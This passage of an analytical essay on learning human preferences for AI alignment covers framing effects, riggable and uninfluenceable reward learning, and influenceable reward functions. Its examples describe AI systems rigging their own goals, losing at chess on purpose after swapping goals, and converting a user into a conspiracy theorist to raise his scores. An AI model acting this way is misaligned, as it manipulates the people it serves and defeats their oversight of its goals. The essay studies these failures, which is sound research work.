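A-plus leads B by −1 and 2, so the most likely answer is "cannot compare". It leads A by 1 and 1, so the most likely answer is that she prefers A-plus.

This extra detail makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that gives sensible answers in the clearest cases can have a convex penalty. A convex penalty is shaped like a single valley, where any path downhill leads towards the lowest point. Without one, training can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest. Their method also requires the developer to know how many objectives there are, which is easier for a self-driving car balancing speed and safety than for a chatbot answering questions about anything.

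A "cannot compare" button would help the renter, who knows that she is torn. It would also let people with non-attitudes avoid making up an answer, as "I don't know" does in surveys. It would do less for Chloe, who might feel sure of her choice after hearing only the survival rate. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students rated their preferences between bets as strong even when they later reversed them. To find people like this, a developer still has to ask the question in more than one way.

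### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Whether any of this is measurement error depends on what developers are trying to measure, and AI researchers often leave that unclear. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and relied heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this can reduce complex ideas, which depend on people's cultures and circumstances, to choices between two options.

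A score that depends on the question's wording is adequate if a developer only wants to predict which answer raters will pick under the usual wording. It is misleading as evidence of what people value, because someone who values honesty presumably still values it when the wording changes. The score also does not show whether a rater who chose the blunt reply already wanted honesty from a chatbot or was considering the matter for the first time.

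Ahmed and colleagues also observe that developers are replacing human raters with synthetic data and AI judges. Developers usually check an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. If those people were expressing non-attitudes, a high rate of agreement would show only that the judge can imitate arbitrary answers. An AI judge might also favour the blunt reply every time, however the question is worded, even though none of the people whose ratings it learned from had a settled view. Testing the judge would not reveal this, so developers need to put the repeated and reworded questions to the human raters.

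## Learning from people when the learner affects what they want

Asking a rater the same question in new words can show that she has no settled view, but it can also lead her to form one. A developer who only wants to measure preferences has no reason to push the answer either way, but an AI system might have one if it chooses its own questions as it works and some answers would make its job easier. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a goal while pursuing it, and defines two properties that limit how far such a system can steer what it learns. A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts that already determine the goal. It is unriggable if the system's actions can't change what it expects to learn on average.

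### The child who asks one parent

In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. She will ask one parent, who will give a definite answer, and she will adopt that career as her goal. Banking is easier to do well at, so she will score 10 if her goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. She behaves like an AI system that maximises its final score, so she asks whichever parent she expects to lead to the higher score. Whether this gains her anything depends on what she believes her parents would say.

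| What the child believes | Chance of banking if she asks her mother | Chance of banking if she asks her father | Uninfluenceable | Unriggable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | No | Yes |
| Her mother would say banker and her father doctor | 100% | 0% | No | No |

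If her parents agree, their shared view settles her career before she asks. Either parent can tell her what it is, and she can't change it. To put this formally, let h be everything the child has done and heard, R a possible goal, and μ a possible world, in which each parent has a particular answer ready. The process is uninfluenceable if we can assign goals to worlds so that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

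The child's actions affect the right-hand side only through what they teach her about which world she is in.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say. The child still can't improve her chance of banking, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because of the families in which the mother would say banker and the father doctor:

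1. Suppose that some fact about such a family already fixed the right career.
2. If the child asks her mother and hears "banker", she becomes certain that banking is right, although her father might have said doctor. Banking must therefore be right in this family.
3. If she asks her father and hears "doctor", she becomes certain that medicine is right, although her mother might have said banker. Medicine must therefore be right in this family.
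4. These conclusions contradict each other, so no fact fixed the career before she asked.

If the child already knows that her mother would say banker and her father doctor, she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking her mother loses her a point whatever her goal turns out to be. She will still ask her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get by asking her father. But asking her mother is worse by the standards of both careers, because it gives her 9 instead of 10 as a banker and 0 instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to a certain loss like this, and that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its goals.

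An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a system will play chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will aim for the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the system swaps the goals and then loses on purpose.

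The case of the independent parents is also fragile. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, the robot finds one parent's diary. If the diary shows that the father favours medicine, the robot can improve its chance of hearing "banking" by asking the mother, so the process becomes riggable. The process stays unriggable whatever the robot finds out only if both answers have a common source. The essay's example is a ghost with firm views about careers, who possesses whichever parent the robot asks.

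Armstrong and colleagues prove that we can always redescribe an unriggable process as an uninfluenceable one that produces the same behaviour. In the example of the independent parents, they assign every family a fixed goal. Where the parents disagree, the goal is half banking and half medicine. Where both would say banker, it is one and a half times banking minus half of medicine. A child who hears "banker" from her mother thinks these two kinds of family equally likely, and the average of their goals is exactly banking. But nobody in the example wants one and a half times banking minus half of medicine, so a goal can be fixed in the mathematics without being anything that a person wanted beforehand.

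### Which wants are there to discover

Different wordings of a question are like the two parents. They agree for Ana and Ben, whose answers no wording would change, but disagree for Chloe, whose answer depends on the wording. If a system treats her answer as final and knows how she reacts to wording, it can choose her preference by choosing its words. It will do so if one treatment is easier to arrange and its score depends on giving her what she says she wants. If it didn't know which way each wording would push her, its learning process might happen to be unriggable, but reading the published experiments on framing would have the same effect as finding the diary.

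Uninfluenceable learning therefore requires a fact that exists before the system asks its question. If only actual choices count as preferences, there is no such fact for a person who has never faced the choice, because her answer helps create the preference. The mentalist and dispositional accounts provide one for Ana, and some of them provide one for Ben, but none does for Chloe. The counterfactual definition does provide facts about what Chloe would choose under each wording. But like the facts about what each parent would say, these don't determine which answer the system should act on.

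*Learning values, or defining them?* contrasts two uncertain questions that help explain the difference. The first is whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which a thorough enough search would settle. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored illegally with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. Everyone already knows what happened in the match, so anyone who still doubts the result has to decide what counts as winning. Asking about Ana's seat is like searching for the teapot, while asking which treatment Chloe "really" prefers is more like arguing about the match.

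Readers of *Uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier essay on the same idea, disagreed about how many human values are in place from the start. One suggested that people build their values by reflecting over time, so a system that treats those values as the cause of present behaviour will learn the wrong ones. Another replied that the values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, because otherwise people would have no reason to care what they would conclude after long reflection. The first answered that people can care about the process of reflection now without already having the values it will produce. This seems right, at least for Chloe, who could want to choose carefully between the two treatments before she prefers either.

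### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with a goal written in an envelope. If designers tell a system to pursue the goal that someone wrote there an hour ago, the system can't change that goal. If they tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. They could instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written during the next hour if the system had been off. The system could still write in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that about what the person would have written.

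More generally, the designers choose a default policy, such as a fixed way of asking questions. The system then pursues the goal it would have learned by following that policy, even if it actually does something else.

The researchers tested this on a small grid. The agent started between a pile of money and a stethoscope, one step from each. The father was also one step away, and the mother was two. Reaching the money gave a reward of 10 if the agent's goal was to be a banker, and reaching the stethoscope gave 1 if its goal was to be a doctor. Each step subtracted 0.1. A standard agent weighted the two careers equally until it first asked a parent, then took that parent's answer as its goal. The counterfactual agent's default was to ask the mother, so its goal was always the career she would have named. The researchers treated her answer as correct. The table shows the average reward from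 each agent's best policy.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own goal | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the standard agent walks to the mother even though it can predict her answer, because banking becomes its full goal only after she has spoken. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent avoids them and takes the money, which is worth 5 to it as long as banking keeps half the weight. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer,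 so it often pursues the wrong career by the mother's standard.

The counterfactual agent does well partly because the researchers used its default to define the correct answer. If they had chosen the father as the default in the first row, the same kind of agent would have gone for the stethoscope. The repair stops the system from choosing its own goal, but it gives whoever sets the default a great deal of power over that goal. Hypothetical choices have the same problem, because someone has to specify the offer. If the default were to quote survival rates, Chloe's fixed goal would be the first treatment, and if it were to quote death rates, it would be the second. The designers would therefore settle her answer when they chose the wording, even though the system couldn't manipulate it.

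A process can also be uninfluenceable and useless. *Reward function learning the learning process* gives two examples, "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" and asking an infant who answers at random. The essay adds that almost any process that relies on human feedback is influenceable, because the system's actions affect the feedback, and suggests that a little rigging may be worth accepting for other benefits. Armstrong and colleagues face a similar trade-off, warning that if people can change a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to rule out rigging therefore have to get the process right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

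### Rewards that the system can influence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that a person has one fixed reward function. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, determines how she scores an AI system's actions, and those actions can change θ. The designers then have to decide which of her states of mind to use when scoring the system's actions.

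For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He hates them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at 100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore do best by converting him, if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets and find a serious problem with each:

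| Whose scores the system tries to raise | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It gains by converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | Bob's original objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | It can hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | It can't aim to help her develop better wants than those |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on her allowed | Doing nothing may be the only option |
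| The person's at the next moment only | It may offer clickbait, and it can't plan ahead |
| Those of one privileged version of her | Someone has to choose the version |
| Those of every version she could become | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Scoring everything by the person's initial wants can still lead the system to change her. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would hate the life once he had it, but a system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

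The last target in the table is the paper's own proposal, ParetoUD. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any that the system could improve on for one version of the person without making things worse for another.

We can try this on Chloe with the earlier scores for her choices. Under each wording, the favoured treatment scores 3, the other treatment 2 and no treatment 1. If doing nothing would leave her untreated, ParetoUD allows the system to arrange either treatment. This is sensible because it uses the preference she has and doesn't invent another.

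But suppose that doing nothing would leave her with a doctor who quotes survival rates, so she would get the first treatment. Arranging the second would lower the score from 3 to 2 as judged under the survival wording, so ParetoUD forbids it. If her doctor quoted death rates, the rule would forbid the first treatment instead. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the objection that ParetoUD is too cautious. A stronger objection is that it protects whatever would have happened anyway, even when that depends only on a doctor's habit.

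The model also assumes that a person has a full set of scores in every state of mind. It can describe how Bob's wants change, but before the doctor speaks it would have to represent Chloe as ranking the treatments or as indifferent between them. Representing her with several scoring functions would avoid this, but the system would then need another rule for acting on them.

### Governing how preferences develop

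Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the model of Carroll and colleagues but think that influence on preferences is normal and often welcome. Teachers and doctors influence what people want, and society expects them to. Kanwal and Tran would therefore have designers govern a system's influence instead of trying to remove it. Their model separates what the system does from how it presents information and asks questions, so wording like that of Chloe's doctor becomes something designers have to answer for. They propose five constraints:

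- Inner coherence: the system should limit conflict between a person's passing wants, practical goals, lasting commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person should not regret how things went.
- Bounded influence: the system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
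- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For bounded influence, let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the person's expected preferences at time t with the system and under the baseline. The constraint is

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \leq B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t,$$

where B limits the total shift and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the shift at any one time.

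The constraints have to be applied together. Bob the conspiracy theorist might be delighted with his conversion, so reflective endorsement alone would allow it, but under epistemic integrity his new false beliefs would count against it. The limit on speed responds to a worry raised in *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong 2017) that a very persuasive system might brainwash someone through a pleasant, seemingly harmless ten-minute chat. However, a limit on speed doesn't distinguish manipulation from good reasons, since a patient who discovers that she has misread a table of survival rates may rightly change her mind at once.

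The most serious difficulty is that, within these limits, the system pursues its best estimate of the person's "true experienced well-being". The constraints might allow one honest conversation that leaves Chloe preferring the first treatment and another that leaves her preferring the second. To choose between them, the system would need to know which future would be better for her, including how well each would satisfy the preferences the conversation had given her. The proposal does not assume that Chloe already preferred one treatment before the conversation, but it relies on a fact about her well-being that nobody can observe directly. Kanwal and Tran admit that their constraints are not the only reasonable ones and that designers still have to decide which changes in a person count as improvements.

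### Agreed standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its role, rather than to satisfy preferences, and that the people with a stake in the system should agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest asking what a good assistant would do. It would recognise that some choices are hard and help the person make an informed decision, without pretending to know which option is best. It would also let her values change without manipulating them, and respect other people's values.

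They observe that much of RLHF already works this way. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and raters can judge whether it meets that standard without saying what they would want for themselves.

This approach has a clear advantage in Chloe's case. A standard could require the assistant to give Chloe both the survival and the death figures, explain the trade-off and leave the decision to her. The assistant could meet that standard even if she had no earlier preference between the treatments. It would still have to learn what each user wants, but it wouldn't have to invent a preference when it found none.

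But people's views about standards may be as unsettled as Chloe's view of the treatments. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes a 1950 survey in which only 36 per cent of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States. That share rose to 73 per cent when interviewers first asked whether American journalists should be able to report freely from the Soviet Union. Stakeholders might have to agree on principles like freedom of the press, and a developer who consulted the public could get either result depending on the order of the questions.

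Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that agreement involves more than a survey, because people can hear each other's reasons, notice that they are treating the two groups of journalists differently, and revise the standard later. That makes the result more defensible, but the discussion would then form some of the views it was meant to draw on. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* similarly concludes that making people's values precise involves choices that are not neutral. For example, people will probably be sober when they decide whether to count what they want when drunk.

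### If the system stops asking

A system with enough data might stop consulting people and extrapolate from what they have said and done. If the want already exists, the system loses information by not asking, but perhaps not much. In the grid experiment, the counterfactual agent could predict the mother's answer, so it skipped the visit and earned 9.9, while the standard agent went to ask her and earned 9.5. Similarly, a system that was certain Ana wanted the window could book it without asking her.

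Few predictions are that reliable, though, and wants change. Asking Ana would let her correct a bad guess, or mention that her knee now hurts and she would rather have the aisle. A system that knew about Ben's fear of heights could safely leave skydiving off a list of presents, but if it never asked him, it might not learn that he had decided to face the fear. Without asking, a system could still learn some of this from other evidence, such as Ana swapping seats on the plane.

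Errors are harder to correct once the system has begun to influence the evidence it learns from. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developers train it to satisfy those early wants, it may encourage the same patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again a year later might not help, because the chatbot could have kept him thinking the same way, and he would then give the same answers.

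When a person would form a preference only by being asked, a system that doesn't ask mainly takes a decision away from them, because there is no earlier preference for it to get wrong. Suppose Chloe has no preference between the treatments yet, and her hospital stops asking patients and gives everyone the first treatment because most past patients chose it after hearing survival rates. The hospital has made a decision that would have been hers, based on a pattern that came partly from how its doctors talk. Patients may also come to favour the treatment they received, as people sometimes do with things they have chosen, and their approval would make it seem that the system had correctly predicted a preference they already had.

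Asking Chloe still influences her, because the doctor has to describe the treatments somehow. But if the doctor gives both sets of figures, she can notice that the wording was affecting her and decide how much an early risk of death matters to her compared with her chances five years later. A system might correctly predict the outcome of that conversation. If she is awake and there is time to talk, the prediction is a poor reason to skip the conversation, because she would form her preference by having it.
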